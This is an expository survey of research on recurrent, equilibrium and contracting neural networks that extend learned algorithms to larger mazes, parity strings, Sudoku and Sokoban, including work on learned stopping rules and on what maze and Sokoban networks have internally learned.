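The strongest maze results so far come from smaller, more local networks. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) used a grid of cells that all follow one learned rule. Each cell's update depends only on the 3 × 3 block around it, and a random selection of cells updates at each step. The network has about 10,000 weights and, after training on 9 × 9 mazes, solved every test maze at both 59 × 59 and 201 × 201. At the largest size it ran for 13,000 steps, compared with 2,000 for the recall network, but needed only about a fortieth of the computation.

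Its training extends the idea behind incremental progress training. A buffer stores grids from earlier training runs, and each batch mixes these with new problems. The network therefore trains on states that have been through many more steps than a single training run contains. The researchers also add noise to some grids, damage others, or swap the target. Bansal and colleagues had used much the same disturbances, but only as tests. Removing the buffer and the disturbances made generalisation much worse.

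The trained network could repair large-scale damage. When the researchers set circular patches of cells to zero after 6,000 steps in 201 × 201 mazes, the network restored the lost parts of the path and then finished the maze.

The task was easier in some ways than the one from 2021. Each maze cell is one grid cell with a label such as "wall" or "endpoint", so the network does not have to interpret pixels. The design also blocks information from passing through walls, which helps solve mazes and which the recall networks had to learn to do.

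### Harder puzzles and larger game boards

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) distinguishes two ways a problem can be harder. Harder chess and Sudoku puzzles take more rounds to solve but have inputs of the same size, so extra iterations provide the rounds they need. Larger mazes and game boards have larger inputs, so success depends on whether the learned rule works regardless of size, which extra iterations can't ensure.

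More iterations have not always helped, even when the board stays the same size. In his dissertation, Schwarzschild reported early success with recall networks that trained on easy Sudoku puzzles and solved some harder ones. Tran and colleagues ran a larger test on a related design, the Tiny Recursive Model, which alternates between updating a working state and revising a draft answer. After standard training on grids with 20% of the digits hidden, it solved 96% of puzzles with 30% hidden but only 32% of those with half hidden. Doubling the number of layers at test time, from 42 to 84, added 0.3 percentage points. The critic raised accuracy on the hardest puzzles to about 38%.

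For Sudoku, Etcheverry and colleagues made better use of extra computation by running their network many times. The network updates randomly chosen cells, so each run can end differently. They trained on puzzles with at least 31 digits given and tested on puzzles with as few as 17. A single run solved 66% of the test puzzles, and taking the most confident answer from 2,048 runs raised this to 98.5%. The selection rule resembles the one from 2021, but it chooses between separate runs instead of iterations of one run.

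Board games against an opponent have been harder. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Palma, Santos and Dias, 2025) combined a recall network with AlphaZero, a method that learns a game by playing against itself and searching ahead, to play games that simulate battles on a map of hexagons. On 5 × 5 maps, the size used in training, the system with search beat a simple scripted opponent on random terrain in 93% of games when it moved first and 80% when it moved second.

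The researchers then trained networks on a simpler game, with a single unit type and no difficult terrain, and tested them on maps of up to 12 × 12. The win rate fell substantially as the maps grew, and extra iterations made no difference. An ordinary residual network did better than the best recall network on the larger maps.

Palma and colleagues suggest that a solution to a small maze may carry over to a large one more directly than a strategy for a small battlefield does. They also note that their networks were trained for only 1,100 steps, compared with 700,000 for the original AlphaZero. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the ordinary network did better, so recall and repetition gave no advantage under these conditions.

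## Choosing when to stop and keeping the repeated step stable

A Deep Thinking network doesn't determine how long it should run, and it can lose a correct answer if it runs too long. Some researchers have therefore trained networks to decide when to stop. Others have tried to make the repeated step settle on an answer, so that extra iterations don't lose it.

### Adaptive computation time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network take a variable number of steps on each input. After every step, an extra unit computes a halting value between 0 and 1 from the network's state. The network stops at the first step where these values add up to at least 0.99. Each earlier step has a weight equal to its halting value, and the last step gets whatever remains of the total weight of 1. For example:

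| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The network stops after step 3, and its answer is the weighted average of the outputs, 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.54. It averages its internal states in the same way before it reads the next input.

Without a penalty for time, such a network would tend to run for as long as possible. Training therefore adds a ponder cost, multiplied by a time penalty τ, to the loss. The ponder cost is the number of steps plus the last step's weight, here 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. The number of steps changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Instead, it reduces the last step's weight by raising the earlier halting values. If the second value rose from 0.5 to 0.69, the first two values would add up to 0.99 and the network would stop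 one step sooner.

Graves had also tried penalising the average stopping time, but networks learned to keep the average low however long they ran. Their first halting value was just below the threshold and the next ones were zero, which left the last step with a tiny weight. Very large states and outputs at that step compensated for the weight.

In the parity test, the network received 64 numbers at once. Between 1 and 64 of them were 1 or −1, and the rest were 0. The network had to report whether the number of 1s was odd. With a single step, a small network was wrong almost 40% of the time, not much better than guessing. With adaptive steps and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. The more successful networks took steps roughly in proportion to the number of non-zero entries. On addition, the most efficient networks took about one extra step per extra digit. On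 sorting, the error fell from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks needed about nine times as much computation.

All these tests stayed within the training range, so they show that a network can match its running time to the difficulty of familiar problems, but not that it can handle longer inputs than it was trained on. The results also depended heavily on τ, and Graves gives no principled way to choose it.

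### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, treat stopping as a matter of chance. At step *n* the network outputs λ(n), the probability that it stops there if it hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step *n* is then

p(n) = λ(n)·(1 − λ(1))·(1 − λ(2))·…·(1 − λ(n−1))

With the values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 from the earlier example, the network stops at step 1 with probability 0.3, at step 2 with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and at step 3 with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14. It continues past step 3 with the remaining probability, 0.21. At test time, the network draws a random number at each step to decide whether to stop, and returns the output of the step where it stops.

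The training loss is

loss = Σ p(n)·loss(n) + β·KL(p, prior)

The first term averages the errors at the different steps, whereas Graves's method averages the outputs and then measures one error. In the first example, no step produced the answer 0.54. PonderNet's training measures each step's error separately, so every step at which the network is likely to stop must give a good answer by itself.

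The second term uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to keep p close to a geometric distribution, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step. If that chance is 0.2, the average is five steps. The term discourages very long runs, but it also encourages the network to give every number of steps some probability, so training explores different running times. The network was much less sensitive to the chosen chance of stopping than Graves's was to τ. It failed on parity only when the geometric distribution's average was about one step.

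Banino and colleagues also tested parity beyond the training range. The inputs were vectors of 96 numbers, with 1 to 48 non-zero entries in training and 49 to 96 in testing. Over ten seeds, PonderNet was almost perfect, while a network with Graves's method did no better than guessing. PonderNet took about five steps, nearly twice as many as on the original test.

This improves on the earlier method, but the input vector was always the same size, so the network never had to handle new positions. Five steps are too few to read 49 or more entries one at a time, as the two-state parity machine does, so the network must combine many entries in each step. Banino and colleagues did not examine how it does this.

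### Solving for the end state

A learned halting unit can itself fail on larger inputs. Wei's adding networks avoided this by running until their state stopped changing. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) builds a similar idea into the definition of a network. Its output comes from a fixed point z\* of the repeated step *f*, for a given input *x*:

z\* = f(z\*, x)

The program can apply *f* repeatedly until the state settles, or use a root-finding method to search more directly for a state where f(z, x) − z is zero.

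Training then needs only the fixed point. If the step is f(z, x) = a·z + b·x, the fixed point is z\* = b·x/(1 − a), and its derivative with respect to *b* is x/(1 − a), regardless of the intermediate states. For larger networks, the implicit function theorem gives the corresponding formula. Because this method doesn't store the state at every iteration, as ordinary training does, its memory use stays constant however many iterations the network runs. *The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner* (2024) uses this method in graph networks that learn algorithms.

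A step may have no fixed point or several, and repeating it can move the state away from one. The step f(z) = 2z + 3 has a fixed point at −3, but starting from 0 it gives 3, 9, 21 and ever larger numbers. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) adds a training penalty on how strongly the step responds to small changes in its state, to discourage this behaviour. A network's state may never settle even when its answers are correct. Knutson and colleagues point out that if the state alternates between two points, as it sometimes did in a maze network, a rule that stops when the state barely changes will never trigger.

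### The same end state from any start

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a network benefits from extra iterations when it is path independent, meaning that its long-run behaviour on an input doesn't depend on its starting state. For example, repeatedly replacing a number *z* with (*z* + 1)/2 brings it closer to 1 from any start, whereas repeatedly adding 1 gives a result that depends on the starting value and the number of steps. A path-independent network needs recall, because without it the network would reach the same end state for every problem.

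To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues used a test much like the one in which Bansal and colleagues swapped features between mazes:

1. Run the network on several problems, usually starting from zeros, and record the end states.
2. Run it on each problem again, starting from the end state of a different problem.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each problem's two end states, and average the results.

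The highest possible score is 1. To see whether the score missed unusual starting points, the researchers used an optimiser to search for starts that would change the result. They did this on 13 × 13 mazes and 64-bit running parity:

| Network | Score | Accuracy | Score from worst start found | Accuracy from worst start found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
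| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Parity, path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Parity, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

They then compared networks trained with different numbers of iterations, learning rates and solvers. The parity networks trained on 32-bit strings and ran for 512 iterations on strings of up to 256 bits. The maze networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes and were tested on mazes of up to 25 × 25. On both tasks, networks with higher scores were more accurate. The same pattern appeared in recognising very blurred digits, inverting difficult matrices and copying the features of links in larger graphs.

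Good training could produce both path independence and accuracy without one causing the other. Anil and colleagues therefore retrained 12 parity networks with changes intended to affect path independence. Starting half the training examples from random noise raised both the path independence score and accuracy on longer strings, as did randomly varying the number of iterations. Penalising the network for reaching similar end states from different starts lowered both.

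These interventions are better evidence than the correlation, but they also change training in other ways. For example, random starts teach a network to recover from errors in its state. One result supports the researchers' explanation quite directly. Some networks trained for only six iterations from random starts did poorly when run for six iterations, but became almost perfect on 64-bit strings when run for much longer.

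The score also tended to be higher on problems that a network answered correctly, so a low score can flag a doubtful answer when the right answer isn't known. A high score doesn't prove that an answer is right, because a network may reach the same wrong answer from every start. Knutson and colleagues found that the path-independent maze network was less accurate on mazes larger than 59 × 59. Its accuracy was the same after 3,000 iterations as after 1,000, which suggests that it had settled on wrong answers.

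### Why a shrinking step must converge

*Rethinking Deep Thinking* builds path independence into the design by making the repeated step a contraction. For a fixed input, a contraction *c* brings any two states *v* and *w* closer together by at least a constant factor K, which is below 1:

distance(c(v), c(w)) ≤ K·distance(v, w)

The smallest K for which this holds is called the Lipschitz constant of the step. The step c(v) = 0.5·v + 3 has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5:

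| Step | Starting from 0 | Starting from 20 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 7.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 6.875 | 1.25 |

Both runs approach 6, which the step leaves unchanged. The same must happen with any contraction. Within a single run, each move is at most K times as long as the one before. If the first move has length *d*, all the moves together cover at most

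d·(1 + K + K² + …) = d/(1 − K)

The state therefore approaches a fixed point. There is only one, because the step would have to bring any two fixed points closer together while leaving both where they are.

The same sum gives a safe rule for stopping. If the latest move had length *d*, the remaining moves add up to at most d·K/(1 − K). In the example, the move to 5.25 has length 0.75, and the remaining distance is also 0.75. The program can stop once the remaining distance is too small to change the answer. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* proves a version of this rule for any repeated step whose remaining movement is small enough. Stopping just because the answer has stayed the same for a while isn't safe, because a state that moves 0.01 per step towards a boundary 1 unit away gives the same answer for about 100 steps and then a different one.

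### Making a Deep Thinking network contract

Nothing in the recall networks of Bansal and colleagues limits how much their features grow. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* trained 30 small ones on running parity and found that most layers could enlarge the features. Repeating such layers can produce numbers too large for the computer to store, during training or later, when a larger problem needs more iterations.

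Their remedy is to limit every part of the recurrent block:

- They divide each layer's weights by slightly more than the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a vector.
- They use only activation functions with a slope of at most 1.
- They replace the residual sum x + B(x) with a weighted average, (1 − γ)·x + γ·B(x), where training sets γ between 0 and 1.

The average is needed because an ordinary residual connection can undo the other limits. If B has a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, adding its output to the state can stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.9. Averaging the two with γ = 0.5 lowers that bound to 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. Recall needs no limit because it adds the same amount to both states, which leaves the distance between them unchanged.

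The researchers describe the resulting constant as approximate. The usual calculation of the spectral norm treats a convolution's weights as a flat table, which can underestimate how much the convolution stretches its input. For example, a filter with three equal weights of 0.577 has a calculated norm of 1, because the squares of its weights add up to 1, but it multiplies a constant signal by 1.73.

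### Parity, mazes, chess and tours

The clearest improvement was on running parity. The researchers trained 30 constrained and 30 unconstrained networks on 32-bit strings, all with 32 numbers per position, and tested them on 512-bit strings. Of the constrained networks, 28 ever exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 2 of the unconstrained ones.

The high failure rate applies to small networks. Esteves and colleagues trained ten networks of the original size, with 400 numbers per position, and all ten were essentially perfect on 512-bit strings. The constraint therefore mainly makes small networks reliable. A layer's weights connect every number at a position to every other, so reducing 400 numbers to 32 means roughly 150 times fewer weights. The paper reports reductions of up to about a thousandfold on some tasks. Part of the gain comes from a different activation function, which the constrained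 networks also used and which improved the unconstrained networks too.

The researchers trained on 17 × 17 mazes and tested on 33 × 33 mazes, a much smaller increase than in the earlier work. Constrained networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes. On chess, the constrained networks performed about as well as the unconstrained ones.

They also tried the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The unconstrained design failed to learn it. The constrained network always outputs a valid tour, because it only rearranges the cities along a fixed loop, and it learned from tour lengths alone, without examples of good tours. It trained on random distances between 15 cities with 45 iterations, then ran for 120 iterations on 30 cities. In the asymmetric version, the distance from A to B can differ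 from the distance from B to A. The table compares its average tour lengths with those of random tours and of the nearest-neighbour rule, which always goes to the closest unvisited city:

| Problem | Network | Random tour | Nearest neighbour | Nearest neighbour, best starting city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cities, symmetric | 3.99 | 7.5 | 2.85 | 2.31 |
| 30 cities, symmetric | 6.02 | 15.0 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
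| 15 cities, asymmetric | 4.66 | 7.5 | 2.82 | 2.09 |
| 30 cities, asymmetric | 7.7 | 15.0 | 3.50 | 2.53 |

The network learned to prefer short links, and this preference carried over to larger problems. But its tours got worse relative to the simple rule's as the number of cities grew. On symmetric problems, they were 40% longer than the rule's with 15 cities and 72% longer with 30.

### What a contraction can't store or send

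A contraction gradually erases differences between states, so the state can't serve as long-term memory. Suppose a network reads one bit per step and tracks parity in its state. The states for odd and even must stay apart, but a contraction shrinks the gap between them at every step. The linear networks that solved parity avoided this with a multiplier of −1, which preserves distances. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* found experimental support for the hypothesis that a purely contracting step cannot count.

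With recall, the network doesn't have to remember the input, but information must still travel from one end of the input to the other, and a contraction weakens it on the way. Suppose two 512-bit strings differ only in the first bit, and the network starts on the second string from its end state for the first. If information moves five positions per iteration, the last position is unchanged after 102 iterations. By then, the distance from the current state to the second string's end state is at most K¹⁰² times the distance between the two end states. Since the last position still has its value from the first end state, the two end states can differ there by at most that amount, which is 36% of the total distance if K is 0.99 but 0.002% if K is 0.9.

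The researchers therefore kept K close to 1, which slowed convergence. But for any fixed K below 1, the difference eventually becomes smaller than the computer's rounding error, so a strictly contracting local step can't solve running parity at every length. Wei's networks avoid this limit because they round each cell to one of a few states, and rounding can push two nearly equal values apart, which a contraction never does.

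Anil and colleagues left open whether forcing a step to contract limits what a network can compute. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, show that the loss can be small if K may vary with the input. One of their examples computes 1/x for *x* between 0 and 1 by repeating

y_new = y − η·(x·y − 1)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − η·x. With η = 0.5 and x = 0.5, this factor is 0.75, and the error falls to a thousandth of its original size in about 25 steps. With x = 0.01, the factor is 0.995, and the same reduction takes about 1,400 steps. The step is simple, with no division and only a gentle dependence on x, but repeating it enough times computes a complicated function, because its fixed point rises steeply as x approaches 0.

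Liu and colleagues proved that steps of this kind can have any locally Lipschitz function as their fixed point. This very wide class contains the functions whose rate of change is limited near each input, though the limit can differ between inputs. The theorem applies to inputs with a fixed number of entries, so it doesn't show that a single step can work for problems of every size. It also doesn't show that training would find such a step. The result is less reassuring for *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, which uses the same limit on K for every input. That caps how sharply the answer can change with the input, a restriction that Liu and colleagues advise against.

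### Settling without strict contraction

Repeating a step can make the state settle even if the step is not a contraction. For example, a step might act on two numbers, *a* and *b*, by replacing *a* with 0.5·a + 5·b and *b* with 0.5·b. Starting from (0, 1), the state goes to (5, 0.5), (5, 0.25), (3.75, 0.125) and (2.5, 0.0625). It first moves to about five times its original distance from the fixed point at (0, 0), but it then converges to that point, as it does from every other start.

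*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* found that successful trained networks strongly amplify changes in a few directions in one step, but that these changes shrink over many steps. The paper reports that limiting the largest one-step amplification, as a strict contraction does, was not an effective way to improve the networks. Adding a training term that penalises how far the state moves in the last training iteration, without otherwise restricting the step, did help.

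One test used sums of 32-bit numbers and increased only the length of the longest carry. When carries were longer than those in training, a generic recurrent network got 12% of the sums right without the extra term and 88% with it. With the term, its accuracy also no longer fell when it ran for 128 steps instead of the 16 used in training. On Sudoku, removing the term from another network lowered its accuracy on harder puzzles from 34% to 3%.

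A network could settle without learning its task. A version of the Sudoku network without connections along rows, columns and boxes settled fastest of all but solved no puzzles. Among networks that had learned their task, however, those that settled kept their accuracy better when run for longer. None of these 17 networks lost more than 0.4 percentage points, while 22% of those whose states drifted lost more than 10 points.

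In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two Tiny Recursive Models on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share solved rose from 59% to 88% for the model with attention and from 74% to 92% for the one without. Most of the puzzles unsolved at step 16 therefore only needed more steps. In the model with attention, the state changed sharply at the step that solved the puzzle, then changed much less. Of the 875 puzzles this model solved, 859 stayed solved for the rest of the run, and it briefly lost the answer to the other 16 before solving them again.

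The researchers then measured how much one step enlarges or shrinks a tiny disturbance, both in the direction in which the state is already moving and in the worst possible direction. The table shows the median factors at step 512 for the version with attention:

| Puzzles | Direction of movement | Worst direction |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by step 16 | 0.25 | 27 |
| Solved later | 0.31 | 27 |
| Never solved | 2.09 | 317 |

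The worst-case factor was above 1 at every state tested, even after the puzzle was solved, so none of these networks was a contraction. Once the puzzle was solved, disturbances in the worst direction died away within 16 steps in the version with attention but lasted longer in the other version.

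## Have maze-solving networks learned dead-end filling?

Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 9 × 9 mazes, and the best ones solved most 201 × 201 mazes. Their accuracy doesn't show which method they used, because these mazes have only one route from start to goal and every correct method gives the same answer. Several researchers have suggested that the networks use dead-end filling, which blocks dead ends until only the route is left. Knutson and colleagues tested this on mazes with loops, where dead-end filling gives wrong answers, and one network nearly always gave the same wrong answers as dead-end filling. But that network also failed on some loop-free mazes that dead-end filling solves.

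### Blocking dead ends

Dead-end filling works on the whole maze at once:

1. Find every open cell that has exactly one open neighbour, leaving out the start and the goal.
2. Block these cells.
3. Repeat until there are no such cells.

In the drawings below, S is the start, G is the goal, # is a wall, and everything outside the drawing is also wall. The second drawing shows the round in which the method blocks each cell, with *o* for cells that stay open. The third does the same for a maze without the wall above the goal.

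```
Maze             Without a loop     With a loop

S # . . .        S # 5 4 3          S # o o o
. # . # .        o # 6 # 2          o # o # o
. . . # .        o o o # 1          o o o # o
. # . # #        2 # o # #          2 # o # o
. # . . G        1 # o o G          1 # o o G
```

In the maze without a loop, the short branch disappears after two rounds and the long one after six, which leaves only the route. Dead-end filling always works in a loop-free maze. Every branch off the route ends in a dead end, so the method removes the branch from the tip inwards. The method never blocks the route, because each cell between the start and the goal has two neighbours on the route.

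In the third drawing, every cell on the loop has at least two open neighbours, so the method can't start blocking there. It leaves open both the four-step route from the central junction to the goal and an eight-step detour. It would also keep a loop that only leads back to the same junction, even though no sensible route would use it.

Dead-end filling suits a network that repeats a convolution. Whether to block a cell depends only on that cell and its four neighbours, which fit in a 3 × 3 block. The rule is the same everywhere and for every maze size, and recall supplies the positions of the start and goal at each iteration. Larger mazes need more iterations because their branches are longer. A loop-free 99 × 99 maze has 4,999 open cells, each two pixels wide. If each of the recall network's five layers per iteration moved the blocking along by one pixel, even a branch of 4,999 cells would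 be filled in about 2,000 iterations.

### Watching a network solve a maze

The idea came partly from a February 2023 experiment in which a researcher trained a recall network on 9 × 9 mazes and plotted its output on a 33 × 33 maze over 40 iterations. The network seemed to mark obvious dead ends as off the route and the start and goal as on it, and both kinds of mark then spread along the corridors. At a junction, the spread paused until marks had arrived from all but one of the branches. The researcher wrote this procedure down before learning that it was a known method, dead-end filling.

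*Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, similarly describes a recurrent convolutional network that seems to discard cells with only one remaining neighbour at each iteration, except for the start and goal. Knutson and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild and colleagues, *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms*, as some evidence that the steps of a recall network agree with those of dead-end filling.

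### Different starts and loops

Knutson and colleagues tested the recall network of Bansal and colleagues, which used progress training, and the path-independent equilibrium network of Anil and colleagues. Both had trained on 9 × 9 mazes without loops, and in every training maze the start was at a dead end. The dead-end starts may not have been deliberate, since Schwarzschild describes the choice of start and end cells as random.

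The researchers varied the size, the start and the number of loops separately. They counted an answer as correct if it was any one of the shortest valid routes.

| Test mazes | Recall network | Equilibrium network |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9, as in training | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 99 × 99 | 100% | Near 100% up to 59 × 59, then lower |
| 9 × 9, start anywhere | 72% | 94% |
| With loops | Falls rapidly as loops are added | Almost the same as the recall network |

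The recall network ran for 3,000 iterations on the larger mazes and solved all 100 mazes at each size. A perfect score on 100 mazes is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The researchers kept these samples small because the largest mazes took hours to run.

When the start could be anywhere, it often had several open neighbours, and the recall network failed on 28% of 9 × 9 mazes. Accuracy fell as the number of open neighbours rose. The failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew, and many of the mistakes were at the start or in the cells next to it. This suggests a local fault in how the network handles the start, because errors that could arise anywhere along the route would be more common in larger mazes. In some mazes, though, the network's answer left out long stretches of the route.

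Dead-end filling has no such difficulty, because it never fills the start, however many neighbours the start has, and it removes every wrong branch. In the training mazes, however, the start had only one open neighbour, which was always on the route, so a network could learn to mark that cell without checking where it led. A network that relied only on this shortcut would fail whenever the start had several open neighbours, but the trained network solved some of those mazes. Knutson and colleagues found no clear difference between the mazes it solved and those it didn't.

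Loops were a more serious problem. The researchers added them by removing each wall between neighbouring positions with a fixed probability, and accuracy fell quickly as this probability rose. Running the recall network for more than 30 iterations didn't change its answers.

### The same wrong answers

When the recall network failed on a maze with loops, its answer usually still contained the loops, which dead-end filling also leaves in place. Knutson and colleagues compared the network with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The two gave the same output on 98.8% of them, including mazes where both were wrong.

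This match is much stronger evidence than accuracy on larger mazes. An unrelated method would be unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes, since a single differing pixel would break the match. The result doesn't extend to start positions with several neighbours, where the network often fails on mazes that dead-end filling solves. Knutson and colleagues therefore conclude only that the network has approximately learned dead-end filling.

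Matching outputs also don't show that the network follows the same steps as dead-end filling. Plain dead-end filling never reopens a blocked cell, so it can't recover if someone blocks part of the correct route. The recall networks did recover when Bansal and colleagues replaced their features with those from a different maze, which probably marked different cells as blocked. The network must therefore do more than update a map of blocked cells. It could, for example, track which directions from each cell might lead to the start or goal, and mark the cell as part of the route if at least two directions remain possible. This method solves loop-free mazes from any starting state. In mazes with loops, it leaves the same loops as dead-end filling if it starts with every direction marked as possible. Nobody has reported testing whether the network works this way.

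The equilibrium network's answers often looked like those of dead-end filling with some pieces missing, especially on large mazes and mazes with many loops. These answers differed from dead-end filling's by several pixels, so exact agreement was low.

### Adding loops to the training data

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with different numbers of loops. They used the same recall design but replaced the equilibrium network with a simpler one because the original was hard to retrain. For comparison, they trained a 30-layer feed-forward network.

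Overall accuracy jumped, especially for the recall network, when the probability of removing a wall from a training maze rose from 0 to 1%. A loop-free 9 × 9 maze has 16 walls that can be removed to make a loop, so at 1% about 15% of the training mazes would contain at least one. Knutson (2025), in *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, took this jump as a sign that the network had switched to emulating a different algorithm.

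The later paper is more cautious, because networks trained on mazes with loops became worse at solving larger mazes. The recall network trained on mazes without loops still solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly, so retraining alone didn't cause the loss. Size and loops are partly confounded in these tests, since a 59 × 59 maze has 841 removable walls and so gets about 50 times as many loops as a 9 × 9 maze at the same probability of wall removal. But the researchers found no algorithm that matched the new networks' answers, and accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like those in training. Networks trained on more varied mazes were therefore right more often than the earlier network, which closely matched a limited algorithm, but their behavior was harder to explain.

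Training on the steps of a search method doesn't necessarily help either. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn’t Help* (2026) reports on recurrent convolutional networks trained to follow classical search strategies in mazes. The networks reproduced these strategies at test time, but in every test of generalisation they did worse than networks trained on answers alone. Their performance collapsed on mazes whose passages were connected differently, whichever strategy they had learned.

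### Correct answers without a fixed point

Knutson and colleagues checked Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that recall networks converge to a fixed point. They ran the recall network for 3,400 iterations and examined the last 400. The change from one iteration to the next often levelled off above zero because the features alternated between two points. This is a limit cycle, a set of states that the network keeps revisiting.

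To count such cases, the researchers used topological data analysis, which describes the shape formed by a set of points. It places a ball around each recorded state and counts how many separate clusters and closed rings the balls form, keeping only those that persist over a wide range of ball sizes. A fixed point gives one cluster and no ring, while a two-point cycle gives two clusters and no ring. The table shows the results for the recall network on 100 loop-free mazes of each size:

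| Long-run behaviour | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 | 29 × 29 | 39 × 39 | 49 × 49 | 59 × 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-point cycle | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Alternating between two rings | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium network reached a fixed point on every maze, but it still made mistakes on 69 × 69 mazes. The recall network solved every maze of that size, even though it rarely reached a fixed point.

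A cycle in the network's internal state doesn't matter if the output stays the same throughout. For example, if the output layer marks a pixel as part of the route whenever some feature is above 0.5, the pixel stays marked while that feature alternates between 0.8 and 1.2. The cycles also aren't evidence against dead-end filling. The method stops changing its map once it has blocked every dead end, but a network can represent that finished map by two different internal states and alternate between them.

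### Goal misgeneralisation or missing information

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a network learns an unintended objective that matches the intended one during training. The researchers wanted the shortest route, but the recall network apparently learned to remove dead ends, which gives the same answer on every loop-free maze. On a maze with loops, it still removes dead ends competently, but the result is no longer the shortest route. The researchers speculate that such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data.

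Another interpretation is that the training data never specified what to do with loops. When a maze has only one route, "mark the shortest route" and "mark whatever isn't in a dead-end branch" require the same output, so a network that learns the second rule still fits its training examples. Knutson and colleagues call the failure "perhaps unsurprising" for this reason, and say that the question of which changes to the test mazes are reasonable is partly philosophical.

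The two readings are compatible, since the missing examples explain why the network could learn the wrong rule and the 98.8% agreement suggests which rule it learned. Neither reading fully explains the failures at the start. A loop-free maze has only one route wherever the start is, so the intended answer is clear. No known alternative objective accounts for the network's mistakes, which look more like ordinary errors on unfamiliar inputs.

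### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The maze studies relied mostly on comparing and watching outputs. Researchers have gone further with a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). The network has three convolutional layers with LSTM gates and runs them three times before each move.

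The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its internal state so that the probe gave a different direction. The network made the corresponding move 49% of the time. Many of the changes that failed would have trapped a box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and required only one to work, the success rate was 82.5%. This is good evidence that the network stores a plan and acts on it.

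The network had also learned to get more computing time. At the start of a level it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. During these circles, its plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 at similar points in other games. When the researchers made the network wait six steps before its first move, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these replaced many of the circles with waiting.

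Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan directly in the network's features, without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them represent future moves of the boxes or the player. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

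The weights between these channels explain much of how the network builds a plan. It starts path segments at the boxes and at the targets, then extends both, square by square, until they meet. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and delete it, much as dead-end filling removes a branch starting from its tip. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression and ran the network on a level with two equally good paths, both paths remained active. They found the main parts of this mechanism in four other networks trained from different seeds.

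These findings changed the researchers' view of whether the network searches. In 2024, they found no sign that it compared the values of several plans, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. In 2025, they argued that it does choose between competing paths and called it a mesa-optimiser, a network that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. The channel values resemble an estimate of how good each move is, but they don't measure the total reward a plan would bring.

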